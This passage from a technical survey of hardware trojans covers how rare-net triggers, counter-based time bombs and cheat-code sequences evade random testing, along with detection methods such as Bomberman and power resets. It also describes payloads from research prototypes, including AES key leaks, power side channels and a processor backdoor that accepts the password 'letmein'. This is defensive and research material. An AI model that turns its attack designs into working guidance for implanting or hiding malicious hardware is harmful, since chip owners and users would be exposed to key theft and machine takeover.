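| 16 coin-toss bits | 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 microseconds |
| RS232-T1700 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 milliseconds |
| RS232-T1200 | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 seconds |
| EthernetMAC10GE-T710 | 6.43 × 10⁻²³ | 330,000 years |
| Ten nets at 0.001 | 10⁻³⁰ | 21 trillion years |

The table's average wait of eight seconds for T1200 assumes a 1.5 GHz clock and treats the figure from Shakya and colleagues as the chance of firing in each cycle. A serial port runs much more slowly, and at 50 MHz the average wait would be about four minutes. Shakya and colleagues also call the trigger a sequential comparator, which suggests that it needs more than one cycle to complete. Even on the table's assumptions, the trigger has about a 37 per cent chance of not firing in the first eight seconds and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of not firing in the first minute.

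Even so, T1200 shows how little a short test can reveal. A test with 100,000 random patterns would have about 1 chance in 118,000 of firing the trigger. At 1.5 GHz, the chip would then fire it by accident within seconds of normal use. An attacker who wanted to choose the moment would need something much rarer, like T710, and would have to supply the right pattern. (With many copies of a chip in use, the first accident comes proportionally sooner.)

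Papers on trojans often report that a trigger did not fire in a random test, but this is limited evidence that it fires rarely. Saravanan and colleagues' trojans did not fire in up to 100,000 random patterns. If an event does not occur in N independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/N, which here is 0.00003. At 1.5 GHz, a trigger with that probability would fire 45,000 times a second. Saravanan and colleagues' triggers respond to sequences of events and may well fire much less often, but the random test alone can't establish this.

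Ghandali and colleagues needed more than 240 hours of computing to simulate their 260 million random inputs. They judged that random simulation could estimate error probabilities down to roughly 2⁻²⁶, or 1 in 67 million. Below about 2⁻⁹⁸, so few inputs would cause an error in their multiplier that software could list them all. They saw no clear way to estimate probabilities between these two values.

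T710's probability is about 2⁻⁷⁴, which is far too small to observe in a random simulation, so the figure must come from a calculation. If that calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate nets, its accuracy depends on how close the nets are to independent.

### Nets that depend on the same signals

The assumption often fails, because many nets in a chip depend on the same inputs. *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) illustrates this with a small circuit with five inputs, x1 to x5, and four nets that a trigger might use.

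| Net | Rare value | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | x1 and x4 are both 0 |
| B | 1 | x2 is 1 and x3 is 0 |
| C | 1 | x3 and x4 are both 0 |
| D | 0 | x3 and x4 differ, and x5 is 0 |

If the inputs are random, each rare value occurs a quarter of the time. For a trigger on A, B and C, the formula gives 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. But when A and B have their rare values, x3 and x4 are both 0, so C has its rare value too. The true probability is therefore 1/16, four times the formula's answer.

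A trigger on C and D would never fire, because x3 and x4 cannot both be 0 and also differ, yet the formula gives a probability of 1/16. With A, B and D, any two of the nets can have their rare values together, but all three cannot, so checking only pairs would miss the problem. Cruz and colleagues' software for inserting test trojans therefore checks each whole set of nets.

The number of input bits also limits how rare a trigger can be. If a trigger depends on k random bits and can fire at all, at least one of the 2ᵏ possible inputs fires it, so its probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ. Adding nets that depend on the same k bits can't lower that minimum. A trigger as rare as T710's would have to depend on at least 74 random bits.

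Lyu and Mishra's experiments indicate how large the error can be. For each of several standard test circuits, they sampled 1,000 eight-net triggers, confirmed with software that each could fire, and applied 100,000 random patterns. Each net had its rare value less than 10 per cent of the time. If the nets were independent, P would be below 10⁻⁸, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the triggers should have fired.

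In c6288, 18.9 per cent of the triggers fired. In s35932, all 1,000 fired, which implies that a typical trigger was thousands of times as likely to fire as the formula allows. Lyu and Mishra attribute this partly to the many rare values in s35932 that can occur together. In three other circuits no trigger fired, which is consistent with the formula. Some of the excess may come from how they chose the triggers, since they removed the impossible ones, which raises the average probability of the rest.

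Chakraborty and colleagues use a safer calculation that starts from the joint probability, the fraction of patterns in which all the rare values occur together. Multiplying this by the number of patterns gives the expected number of firings, whether or not the nets are independent. The joint probability is hard to find because it requires either a simulation long enough to catch some firings or an analysis of the logic that the nets share.

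Cycles can also depend on one another. A net may keep its value for a long time, for example while a chip waits for data. Suppose T1200's condition lasted 1,000 cycles each time it occurred. If it still held in the same fraction of cycles overall, separate occurrences would be 1,000 times less frequent, and the average wait at 1.5 GHz would rise from 8 seconds to about 2 hours. A test would then have to run much longer to have the same chance of catching an occurrence.

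### Rare nets in the Ethernet controller

Shakya and colleagues counted the rare nets among the controller's 102,669 nets using transition probability, the chance that a net changes value from one cycle to the next. This is closely related to how often the net has its rare value. If that value occurs with a small probability p, independently in each cycle, the net changes with a probability of about 2p.

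| Transition probability below | Number of nets | Share of all nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,783 | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 7,003 | 6.8% |
| 0.001 | 367 | 0.36% |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.10% |

An attacker can pick four of the 99 rarest nets in about 3.8 million ways. *DETERRENT* (2022) gives a similar example of a design with 150 rare nets, which has about 20 million possible four-net triggers. Both figures are upper limits because some of these combinations could never occur.

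If four of the 99 nets were independent and could take their rare values together, P would be below about 10⁻¹⁶, and the average wait at 1.5 GHz would be more than two months.

In b19, a test circuit with 70,259 nets, 4,530 (6.4 per cent) fall below 0.0001, compared with 0.1 per cent in the controller. Depth partly explains why some nets are so rare, because a net that comes after many gates usually needs more conditions to hold at once. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) confirms that deeper nets tend to be rarer, but it also found extremely rare nets at modest depth, where the inputs had very little control over them.

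The counts for the Ethernet controller rest on the assumption that every input and every flip-flop output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is seldom true of real data. If an adder mostly handles small positive numbers, its highest-order bits are almost always 0, although they would be 1 half the time with random inputs. Whether a net is rare therefore depends on the application, and a trigger that never fires by accident for one customer may fire regularly for another. *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs* (2020) estimates rare nets in adders and multipliers from the statistics of their inputs.

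Researchers also set different thresholds for "rare". Chakraborty and colleagues include any value that occurs up to 20 per cent of the time, while Lyu and Mishra use 10 per cent for small circuits and 0.5 per cent for two larger ones. The results also depend on how rarity is measured. Shakya and colleagues found no net in s35932 with a transition probability below 0.1, but Lyu and Mishra, who counted how often each value occurred in a simulation, found 1,152 rare signals in the same benchmark.

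## Counters, sequences and external signals as triggers

An attacker can make a trojan wait a long time by using a counter instead of searching for rare values. The counter changes constantly but reaches any particular number only after a known number of steps. A trojan that acts when its counter reaches a set value is called a time bomb. If the clock drives the counter, the trojan fires after the same number of ticks whatever data the chip is handling, so multiplying the probabilities of rare values can't estimate when it will fire.

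### The delay of a time bomb

Maragkou and Jantsch (2023), in *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*, use a time bomb as their basic example of a trojan. Its counter has k bits, and the trigger fires when every bit is 1, which is the value 2ᵏ − 1. If the counter starts at 0 and advances at each tick of a clock running at f ticks per second, the delay in seconds is:

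T = (2ᵏ − 1) / f ≈ 2ᵏ / f

| Bits in the counter | Delay at 1 GHz |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 millisecond |
| 32 | 4.3 seconds |
| 40 | 18 minutes |
| 48 | 3.3 days |
| 56 | 2.3 years |
| 64 | 585 years |

Waksman and Sethumadhavan give the same 18 minutes for 40 bits in *Tamper Evident Microprocessors*. Each extra bit doubles the delay, so going from 4.3 seconds to 2.3 years takes only 24 more flip-flops. A 56-bit counter would add about 0.26 per cent to the 21,830 flip-flops in the Ethernet controller that Shakya and colleagues analysed. The attacker can also set the trigger to a value below the counter's maximum. For example, a delay of exactly one year at 1 GHz needs 55 bits.

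According to Waksman and Sethumadhavan, random tests of a design typically last no more than millions of cycles, and a chip running at 1 GHz completes a million cycles in a millisecond. Engineers run these tests in a simulator, which is far slower than the chip. A simulator running at 10,000 cycles a second would take five days to finish a 32-bit count and about three and a half years to finish a 40-bit one. A finished chip at 1 GHz completes the 40-bit count in 18 minutes, so running a sample for a week would set off a 48-bit time bomb, but not a 56-bit one.

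*Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, a later paper by Waksman and Sethumadhavan, calls time bombs completely undetectable by validation, since nobody can know whether a test has run long enough. This is true of tests that only run the design and watch its outputs, but not of validation in general, because engineers can also look for the counter itself.

### Clock ticks, events and resets

A trojan can count events other than clock ticks, such as cache misses, which occur when a processor doesn't find data in its fast local memory and has to fetch it from further away. If the events arrive at an average rate of r per second, a counter that fires at the value V takes about V / r seconds. An event that happens once a second would fill a 16-bit counter in 18 hours, while a counter of clock ticks would need 46 bits to wait that long at 1 GHz. The attacker saves 30 flip-flops but can no longer predict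 the delay, because r depends on what the customer does with the chip.

Ordinary flip-flops lose their contents when the power goes off, so switching a chip off sends both kinds of counter back to the start. A 48-bit time bomb would never fire in an office computer that somebody shuts down every evening, but it would fire within four days in a server that runs for months. (A reset signal is weaker than a loss of power, since it clears only the flip-flops connected to it.)

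Waksman and Sethumadhavan turned this into a defence. Their design cuts the power to each untrusted unit for one or a few cycles, at intervals shorter than the test the unit has already passed. Before each cut, the processor saves its place in the program to main memory, then resumes from there afterwards. The trojan can't save its count the same way, because the unit made no incorrect writes during a test longer than the interval. In simulations of a processor, resets every 10 million cycles had no significant effect on speed, and resets every million cycles slowed it by about 0.3 per cent. The defence fails if the unit contains hidden flash or other memory that survives a power cut. Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest wearing out any such memory with repeated power cycles, or inspecting a few copies of the chip for it.

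Regular power resets give a firmer guarantee against a trojan that counts clock ticks than against one that counts events. Suppose a unit passes a test of a million cycles that includes 5,000 cache misses, and in use it loses power every million cycles. A trojan that waits for two million ticks can never fire. One that waits for 20,000 cache misses also passes the test, but it fires as soon as a program causes that many misses between two resets.

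Waksman and Sethumadhavan thought that resets would also work against event counters, since these ultimately depend on the clock. A decade later, Trippel, Shin and colleagues argued in *Bomberman* that resets work only against counters that advance by equal steps at regular ticks, because engineers can't practically verify the less predictable kinds for the whole interval between resets. The cache-miss example supports their argument, although frequent resets would still stop any event counter that needs more events than can occur in one interval.

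Imeson, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*, studied timers with no fixed firing time. Trippel and colleagues explain that the randomness comes from phase noise, tiny irregularities in a signal's timing, which determines when the counter advances. A trigger that waits for a single random event is as likely to fire during a test as at any other moment, which is why Waksman and Sethumadhavan doubted that randomness would help an attacker much. Waiting for 1,000 such events makes the delay much more regular. If the average delay is a year, the standard deviation is only about 12 days.

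### Sequences and "cheat codes"

Memory also lets a trigger recognise a sequence of values. Waksman and Sethumadhavan describe an entry in a hardware-backdoor contest that broke a unit when the characters "new haven" arrived in that order. Each character takes 8 bits, so a combinational trigger for the whole phrase would have to compare 72 nets at once. A sequential trigger can compare 8 nets and use 4 flip-flops to count how many of the nine characters have arrived. If the wrong character arrives, it goes back to an earlier point in the phrase.

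If the characters are random, the chance that a given run of nine matches the phrase is 1 in 256⁹ (2⁻⁷²), or about 1 in 4.7 × 10²¹. This meets the standard in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014), which requires that a trojan have a negligible chance of activating during tests, in practice about 2⁻⁶⁴ or less. But real traffic isn't random, and any message containing the Connecticut city's name in lower case would activate the trojan.

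In 2010, Waksman and Sethumadhavan divided digital triggers into time bombs and "cheat codes". They reasoned that only input data and the passage of time determine the state of a digital processor, so a digital trigger has to use one or both. A cheat code is data that the attacker sends to activate the trojan. In a later paper, they distinguished single-shot codes, which arrive all at once, from sequence codes, which arrive in pieces. On a 64-bit processor, for example, a single-shot code could be an instruction to store a particular value at a particular address, one of 2¹²⁸ possible pairs.

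Of the contest's 19 digital attacks, 11 used single-shot codes, five used sequences and three were time bombs. The Illinois Malicious Processor used a sequence of bytes to gain access to protected memory and a single-shot code, sent as a special network packet, to start its hidden firmware.

The division between time bombs and cheat codes only partly matches the older one between combinational and sequential triggers. A single-shot cheat code can use a combinational trigger, while a sequence code and a time bomb both need memory. The newer division is more useful for choosing a defence, because resets do little against cheat codes. A reset clears a half-finished sequence from the recogniser, but the attacker can send the sequence again.

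Waksman and Sethumadhavan propose countering cheat codes by scrambling data before it enters an untrusted unit and unscrambling it on the way out, so that the trojan never receives the expected value. They counter sequences by reordering the inputs or adding dummy ones. Scrambling is easy when a unit only moves data but harder when it has to calculate with the data, as three of the eleven main modules in the OpenSPARC T2 processor core do. For those three, they suggest having different designers build versions of the same module and comparing the results.

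### A definition of time bombs

Trippel and colleagues defined time bombs by their behaviour instead of by the appearance of a counter. In their definition, a time bomb comes steadily closer to firing for as long as the chip runs without a reset. While it is waiting, two things must be true of the values it stores:

- it never repeats a value without a reset;
- it never goes through all its possible values without firing.

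A trigger that repeats a value has lost some of its progress, as a sequence recogniser does when it receives a wrong character, and is classed as a cheat code. A register that has gone through every possible value without causing harm can't be a time bomb, because none of its values sets off an attack.

The definition covers more than conventional counters. A trigger stored in one register has four variants, because its steps can be equal or unequal and can come at regular clock ticks or at irregular events. Two more variants spread the count over several registers, either of the same type or of different types. Together, the registers can take longer to repeat a state than any one of them does alone, just as a clock's minute hand returns to the same position every hour but the two hands together take 12 hours to repeat a position.

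The Bomberman software first treats every register in a design as suspicious, along with the combinations of registers that feed the same logic. It then tracks their values in a simulation and clears any register or combination that repeats a value or takes every possible value. Engineers inspect the rest.

Trippel and colleagues put all six variants into four open-source designs: an encryption circuit, a serial port and two processors. They ran 75 random encryptions on the encryption circuit. The 8-bit registers soon went through all 256 values, but 32-bit and 128-bit registers have far too many values for that. So they ran the same 75 encryptions again without a reset. The legitimate registers depended on the data and so repeated their values, while the time bombs kept advancing. After about 1,200 cycles, only the trojans were still suspected.

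Bomberman found all six variants in every design, with a false-positive rate below 1.2 per cent. In one RISC-V processor, it flagged 19 registers or combinations of registers, of which six belonged to trojans. Ten of the others had never changed value in the simulation, and three were ordinary timeout or performance counters. A performance counter, which records clock cycles or cache misses for engineers, behaves as the definition requires, but it isn't a time bomb because it has no payload. Someone has to confirm by hand that the payload is absent.

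The software can't miss a time bomb that fits the definition, because it rules out only registers that violate it. However, Trippel and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a trigger with logic to reset itself, which counts as a cheat code, and the analog trojan A2, which stores its progress as charge on a capacitor.

### Signals from outside and physical conditions

Many cheat codes are also external triggers in Trust-Hub's sense, since they arrive as user input or as the output of another component. A memory chip or network controller that the attacker also controls could send the code during normal operation, without a dishonest user. Maragkou and Jantsch list published triggers, some of which respond to data patterns at particular memory addresses and others to chosen input images.

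A radio signal would let the attacker act from a distance, but the device must be able to receive it. Maragkou and Jantsch describe a suspicion that a remote command disabled a Syrian military radar in 2007 through a kill switch in its microprocessor. Officials never revealed the details, and the public doesn't know which microprocessor it was, so the case shows only that people take such triggers seriously.

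The division into time bombs and cheat codes doesn't cover triggers based on temperature, voltage or ageing. Waksman and Sethumadhavan assume a digital trigger written into the design code and leave external factors such as temperature for future work. An attacker can sometimes activate a physical trigger remotely. For example, when several customers share one FPGA in a data centre, one customer's circuit can cause timing faults in another's.

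Ageing works as a slow clock. Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging*, mention earlier work on trojans that wear-out triggers, and they explain how ageing slows a chip. While a transistor is in use, defects build up in it and raise its threshold voltage, Vₜ, the voltage at which it switches on. If V is the supply voltage, the transistor's delay is roughly proportional to:

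1 / (V − Vₜ)²

If ageing raises the threshold voltage, Vₜ, from 0.3 to 0.325 volts, the delay grows by about 8 per cent at a supply of 1 volt and by 19 per cent at 0.6 volts. Suppose an attacker has slowed a chain of gates to 0.95 nanoseconds in a chip with a clock cycle of 1 nanosecond. The chip would work when new, but after this much ageing at 1 volt, the chain would take about 1.02 nanoseconds and the flip-flop at its end could store the wrong bit.

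Resetting a chip doesn't repair an aged transistor, although lowering the voltage can reverse some of the damage. The attacker has little control over when the trojan activates, because ageing depends on how the customer runs the chip. Surabhi and colleagues use ageing to detect trojans. They combine it with a faster clock and look for unusual patterns of errors in the outputs. This method identified trojans in simulated encryption circuits with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

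### Who controls the moment of attack

| Trigger | What sets the moment | What the attacker needs once the chip is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Counter of clock ticks | A delay fixed before manufacture, starting at power-up | Nothing |
| Counter of events | The customer's workload | Nothing, or a program that causes the events |
| Single value or sequence | Whoever sends the data | A program, message or file that reaches the chip |
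| Output of another component | Whoever controls that component | Influence over the component |
| Radio signal | The sender | A transmitter within range |
| Temperature or voltage | The surroundings, the workload or a person nearby | Nothing, or a way to change the condition |
| Ageing | How long the chip has run, and at what voltage | Nothing |

A cheat code gives the attacker the most precise control, provided the attacker can get the data into the machine. Waksman and Sethumadhavan argue that only time bombs matter when a state buys hardware from another state but lets only trusted staff use it. This is nearly right for the digital triggers they cover, but "trusted staff" has to include everyone whose files and messages reach the machine. Ageing and temperature triggers would also work without any help from a user.

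An attacker needs no access to the chip to trigger a time bomb, and Waksman considers it the best value for an attacker's effort when its payload is also simple. But the attacker can't postpone or cancel it. It also measures time since power-up rather than reading the date, so identical chips go off at different times unless their owners switched them on together. A data centre restarting after a power cut would start the count on thousands of chips at once. If a trojan read the date from the computer's calendar instead, its trigger would depend on data, and anyone able to change the calendar could reschedule the attack.

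Trippel and colleagues want to eliminate time bombs because this would force attackers at the design stage to use triggers that need contact with the chip after delivery. That would help most with machines that have no network connection, and less with a chip that constantly processes data from outsiders.

### The four properties of Haider and colleagues

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) formally defines a class of trojans called H_D, where D stands for deterministic. A trojan belongs to H_D if it has a digital trigger, delivers its payload through the chip's normal outputs, and sits in a circuit whose correct outputs can be predicted exactly from its specification and inputs. A trojan in a true random number generator is outside the class because nobody can predict the generator's correct output.

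The trigger condition is the event that activates the trojan, and the trigger signal is the set of wires that carries the activation to the payload. Four properties describe a trojan in the class.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| d, trigger signal dimension | The number of wires in the widest trigger signal |
| t, payload propagation delay | The largest number of clock cycles between the trigger signal and its effect at an output |
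| α, implicit behaviour factor | The probability that the output is still correct although the trojan has fired |
| l, trigger signal locality | The greatest distance between any two wires of the trigger signal, counted in gates or flip-flops |

The simplest example is a half adder, which adds two bits, A and B. Its sum output is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The trojan fires when A equals B and outputs B in place of the sum. If both bits are 1, the output is 1, which is wrong. If both are 0, the output is 0, which is correct, so the firing is undetectable from the output. With random inputs, α, the fraction of firings that cause no visible error, is therefore 0.5. A single wire activates the payload, so d is 1, and the effect appears in the same cycle, so t is 0.

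A trojan with d = 1 has one wire that keeps the same value until the trojan fires, so a tester can look for wires that never change. With d = 2, the signal might be a difference between two wires that normally agree. Each wire switches between 0 and 1 all the time, so the tester has to compare the two. A larger d means more combinations of wires to check, while a small l lets the tester skip combinations of wires that are far apart.

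The same trojan can be described by more than one set of values. For a time bomb that fires at 1,000, the trigger signal could be the value 1,000 with t = 0, or the value 990 with t = 10, because 990 always leads to 1,000. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each trojan a region of possible values instead of a single set.

They applied the scheme to 70 of Trust-Hub's trojans. Forty belong to H_D, all with d = 1. Half of these have t = 0, and the largest t is 8. The values of α range from almost 0 to 0.99, but they are rough estimates, made by taking the shortest chain of gates from the trigger to an output and multiplying a probability for each gate. They gave each XOR gate a probability of one half, although an XOR gate passes on every change in one of its inputs. They describe the results as upper bounds.

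They argue from these figures that the public benchmarks cover only the simplest trojans in the class. In principle, d can be as large as the number of wires in the circuit. In the Ethernet controller, a trigger could require each of the 102,669 nets to be 0, require it to be 1 or ignore it, so the number of possible combinations has nearly 49,000 digits. Most would be impossible or useless to an attacker, but nobody could test a detection method on more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Two detection tools, VeriTrust and FANCI, had caught all of Trust-Hub's trojans in their designers' tests, but three of VeriTrust's designers then built trojans that escaped both. Haider and colleagues point out that one of those trojans has d = 2.

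Their own demonstration, a trojan called XOR-LFSR, is less convincing. They prove that its d is at least about 2 when its register has 256 bits. But the trojan fires after roughly as many cycles as it has flip-flops, so this version would fire after about 256 cycles, well within any ordinary test. They concede that it is "somewhat contrived" and that its size might make it detectable.

The class defined by Haider and colleagues excludes always-on trojans, side-channel payloads and circuits with unpredictable behaviour. These exclusions remove 30 of the 70 Trust-Hub trojans. Eleven of the 30 are in small processors and are excluded because a processor's specification allows some freedom in the timing of its outputs. The class also omits analog and physical triggers.

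None of the four properties measures how often the trigger condition occurs or who can cause it. The half-adder trojan triggers on half of all random inputs, yet it can have the same d, t, α and l as a time bomb that triggers after two years.

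## What payloads have done in working prototypes

The payload is the part of a trojan that does the harm once the trigger activates it. Researchers have built payloads that leak data, give an attacker control of a processor, stop a chip from working or make it work worse. Most classification schemes also have a class for changed functionality, but changing a function is usually a way to cause one of these four effects. For example, flipping a single bit can reveal a key, switch off memory protection or ruin a calculation, depending on the bit.

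A simulation can show that a payload's logic works. An FPGA prototype can also run the payload at a realistic speed with real software, and a manufactured chip can show whether it still works despite small manufacturing variations.

### Leaks through ordinary outputs

A trojan can leak a secret through the chip's existing output pins. The simplest payload is a multiplexer that replaces normal output with secret data, but a trojan can also cause the circuit itself to reveal the secret.

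*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues) describes an early trojan from IBM that existed only in simulation. It switched off parts of an RSA encryption circuit a certain number of cycles into a calculation, which made the circuit leak its key. The trojan took up the area of 406 gates and used a 16-bit counter for timing. King's group points out that it could steal only RSA keys, so an attacker would have to build another circuit to steal keys for another cipher.

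*A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020) describes an attack on AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in a series of rounds. Each round combines the data with a different round key, which the chip derives from the secret key. The sequential trojan masks the effect of all but one round key, so the attacker can work out that key from the output. With an OR gate as the payload, the trojan forces an intermediate value to all 1s.

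The simplest case is a trojan that acts just before the chip adds the last round key. The chip adds the key with XOR, so if the data is all 1s, the output is the round key with every bit flipped. For example, a round key of 0110 would come out as 1001. In AES-128, anyone with one complete round key can calculate the original key.

After that, the attacker needs only a copy of the affected output, which may be easy to get if the chip sends encrypted messages over a network. One block could contain the whole key. But that block no longer contains the encrypted message, so the recipient can't decrypt it, and a tester who compared the output with a correct calculation would notice the difference. An attacker might hope that one bad block among millions would be mistaken for a transmission error.

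### Leaks through power consumption

Lin, Kasper and colleagues designed two always-on trojans that leak information through the chip's power use, intending that only the trojan's builder could read it (*Trojan Side Channels*, 2009).

The first design uses a 20-bit shift register to generate a fixed sequence of bits that looks random. The trojan scrambles each of eight key bits by combining it with a bit of the sequence, and the result controls whether a group of eight flip-flops switches and draws extra current. The eight groups and the register use 84 flip-flops in total.

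The attacker knows the sequence and can use it to recover a signal much weaker than the chip's normal variations in power. Suppose the trojan raises or lowers the power by s in each cycle, depending on the scrambled bit, and the chip's other activity adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The attacker flips the sign of each measurement according to the known sequence and averages N of them. The signal remains s, but the noise falls to σ/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise is:

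s√N / σ

If the signal is a hundredth of the noise, averaging 250,000 measurements gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, enough to read the bit reliably. At one measurement per cycle on a 24 MHz chip, this takes about a hundredth of a second. Someone who doesn't know the sequence gets an average close to zero.

Lin's group explains that a tester who can set the key could also average many measurements with one key, flip a single key bit, average again and subtract one average from the other. The difference reveals the sequence, which the tester can use to reconstruct the shift register.

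The second design replaces the shift register with selected bits of the plaintext, the data that the chip is encrypting. An outsider would have to guess which of the 128 plaintext bits the trojan uses and in what order. There are about 2⁵⁵ possibilities for a trojan that uses 8 bits and about 2¹¹⁰ for one that uses 16.

Lin and colleagues tested this design on an FPGA running the part of AES that derives the round keys. They recorded 20,000 power traces, which are measurements of the chip's power use over time, and calculated how strongly each guess at the key bits correlated with them. The correlations were all below about 0.07. But with 20,000 traces, chance typically produces correlations of about 1/√20,000, or 0.007, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be easy to distinguish from chance.

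A companion paper, *MOLES* (Lin, Burleson and Paar, 2009), reduced the payload to fewer than 50 gates. Attached to a simulated AES circuit in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the payload leaked several bits at a power level below the chip's noise. Neither paper reports a manufactured chip, and *MOLES* lists experimental tests of detectability as further work.

*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) describes power measurements on 25 copies of a chip with trojans in its encryption circuits. The payload is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously, and its current depends on two key bits at a time. The values 11, 10, 01 and 00 appeared on an ammeter as four separate steps. In one circuit the steps were about 60 microamps high, although the design called for about 200. *A Side-Channel Hardware Trojan in 65nm CMOS with 2µW precision* presents a manufactured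 prototype that also leaks several bits at once.

These attackers need to measure the chip's current, which usually requires physical access to the device or its power supply. The four-step trojan is easy to read with ordinary equipment, but as Lin's group remarks, a larger leak is easier for everyone to detect, including testers.

### A leak in a provably protected cipher

Designers who worry about side channels often use masking, which splits each secret bit into several random bits called shares. With three shares, the secret bit x is:

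x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃

The symbol ⊕ means XOR. If x is 1, the shares can be 100, 010, 001 or 111. As long as all four are equally likely, any two shares reveal nothing about x. The chip then computes in separate circuits that each receive only two of the three shares. This design provably resists the simplest class of power attacks, in which the attacker looks at average power use.

The proof requires the shares to stay evenly distributed after every step, a property called uniformity. Some calculations would break uniformity, so designers add a correction term, C, to two of the circuits. The two copies cancel when the shares are combined, because C ⊕ C = 0, so the result doesn't change.

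In *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019), Ghandali, Moos and colleagues slowed both copies of these correction terms by the same amount. An attacker activates the trojan by raising the clock frequency above the chip's specified limit, so that neither copy arrives in time. The encryption is still correct, but the shares are no longer uniform and the power use reveals the secret.

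Ghandali's group had two chips made, with 65- and 90-nanometre features, and ran a small cipher called PRESENT on them. Each chip has four states.

| State | 65 nm chip | 90 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and protected | Up to 33 MHz | Up to 56 MHz |
| Unstable | 33–38 MHz | 56–61 MHz |
| Correct but leaking | 38 MHz to about 1 GHz | 61 MHz to about 1 GHz |
| Incorrect | Above about 1 GHz | Above about 1 GHz |

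The upper limits are estimates, because the chips' input circuits couldn't carry such a fast clock.

At 25 MHz, the researchers found no leakage in 50 million traces from the 90-nanometre chip or 80 million from the other. One statistic for the 90-nanometre chip occasionally crossed the alarm threshold, but it measured a more complex kind of leakage that the proof doesn't cover. To check that their equipment could find a leak, they switched off the chip's random numbers, which disables masking, and one million traces were then enough to detect leakage.

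The researchers then raised the clock to 85 MHz on the 90-nanometre chip and 50 MHz on the other. Both chips leaked, and the researchers recovered a four-bit piece of the key from about 25 million traces on the first and 40 million on the second. An attacker can usually reuse the same traces for the other pieces. At 1,000 traces a second, collecting 25 million would take about seven hours, and the attacker would need to control the clock and measure the power throughout.

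The mathematical proof is correct, because it describes the logic and assumes every signal arrives on time. An evaluation laboratory could check the whole netlist, test the chip at its permitted speeds and still pass it.

These chips would be less likely to escape detection. The unmodified cipher could have run at gigahertz speeds, while the altered 65-nanometre version was protected only up to 33 MHz. Ghandali and colleagues accepted this loss because the input circuits couldn't deliver a faster clock and they wanted the first chips to work. They also added delay gates, which pass a signal on late without changing it, and this increased the circuit's area by about 0.4 per cent. *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan* (Ender, Ghandali and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version that attacked the same cipher on an FPGA, where the method can work by rerouting signals without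 extra logic.

The chips therefore prove that the mechanism works in silicon, but they don't prove that anyone has made it stealthy there. Ghandali's group recommends that protected chips monitor their own clock and supply voltage, because lowering the voltage also activates the trojan.

### King's malicious processor

Privilege escalation can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whatever its purpose. King's group added two mechanisms to the Leon3 processor so that it would support many attacks instead of just one.

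| Version of the processor | Logic gates | Added gates | Added lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,787,958 | | |
| With unchecked memory access | 1,788,917 | 959 (0.05%) | 68 |
| With hidden firmware | 1,789,299 | 1,341 (0.08%) | 117 |

The first mechanism turns off the memory checks when a chosen sequence of bytes arrives. An ordinary program can then search the operating system's memory for its own record and change the user listed there to root, the account with full control. The attacker must first get a program onto the machine, but it can run with the lowest privileges.

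The second mechanism, called shadow mode, runs hidden firmware from reserved parts of the processor's cache. To load this firmware, the attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system brings the packet's bytes into the processor when it checks them for transmission errors. The trojan detects the bytes and stores the contents as firmware, and the operating system then discards the packet.

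King's group used this to build a login backdoor. The firmware waits until someone enters the password "letmein", then makes the password check succeed for any account, including root. It unloads itself after one successful login. The group ran this attack and the memory attack on an FPGA system with Linux. A third attack, which ran only in a simulator, steals passwords by looking for programs that display the word "Password:", recording what the user types next, and sending it out over the network.

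The login attack slowed the machine very little. King's group measured how much longer a set of ordinary programs took while an intruder logged in and stole the password file. The average increase was 1.34 per cent with the backdoor and 1.32 per cent on an unmodified machine when the intruder already knew the root password, so nearly all the delay came from the theft itself.

Programs took 13 per cent longer when the backdoor stayed active the whole time, because its firmware took cache space from them. The slowdown of about 12 per cent that Tehranipoor and Koushanfar report therefore comes from keeping the backdoor permanently active, not from the added gates themselves. The test machine had unusually small caches, of 4 and 8 kilobytes, so the same firmware might slow a larger processor less.

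One part of shadow mode was incomplete. The FPGA system used a small piece of software to pass certain events to the hidden firmware, but a finished trojan would have to do this in hardware. The full design may therefore need slightly more than 1,341 gates, though this is unlikely to change the conclusion much.

IBM's 406-gate trojan could steal only one kind of key. King's trojan used about three times as many gates, with the great advantage that the attacker could decide what to steal after the chip was already in use. The attacker still needs a way into the machine. A processor with no network connection would need an accomplice or an infected file, and King's group suggests the first block of a USB drive as another way to deliver the firmware.

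In *Designing and implementing a Malicious 8051 processor*, Santos and Fei (2012) describe several trojans they built for a 2011 student competition, using the 8051, a small processor design from around 1980. The A2 trojan gains control of the processor it is built into by changing a single privilege bit.

### Halting, corrupting and destroying

Denial of service covers at least three kinds of harm, which an owner can tell apart by switching the chip off and on again.

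A payload might halt a chip by blocking the clock or holding part of the circuit in reset, and a single well-placed gate can be enough. After the power is cycled, the chip usually works until the trigger fires again. A time bomb with a three-day delay would therefore stop a server every three days, and the owner might well blame faulty software.

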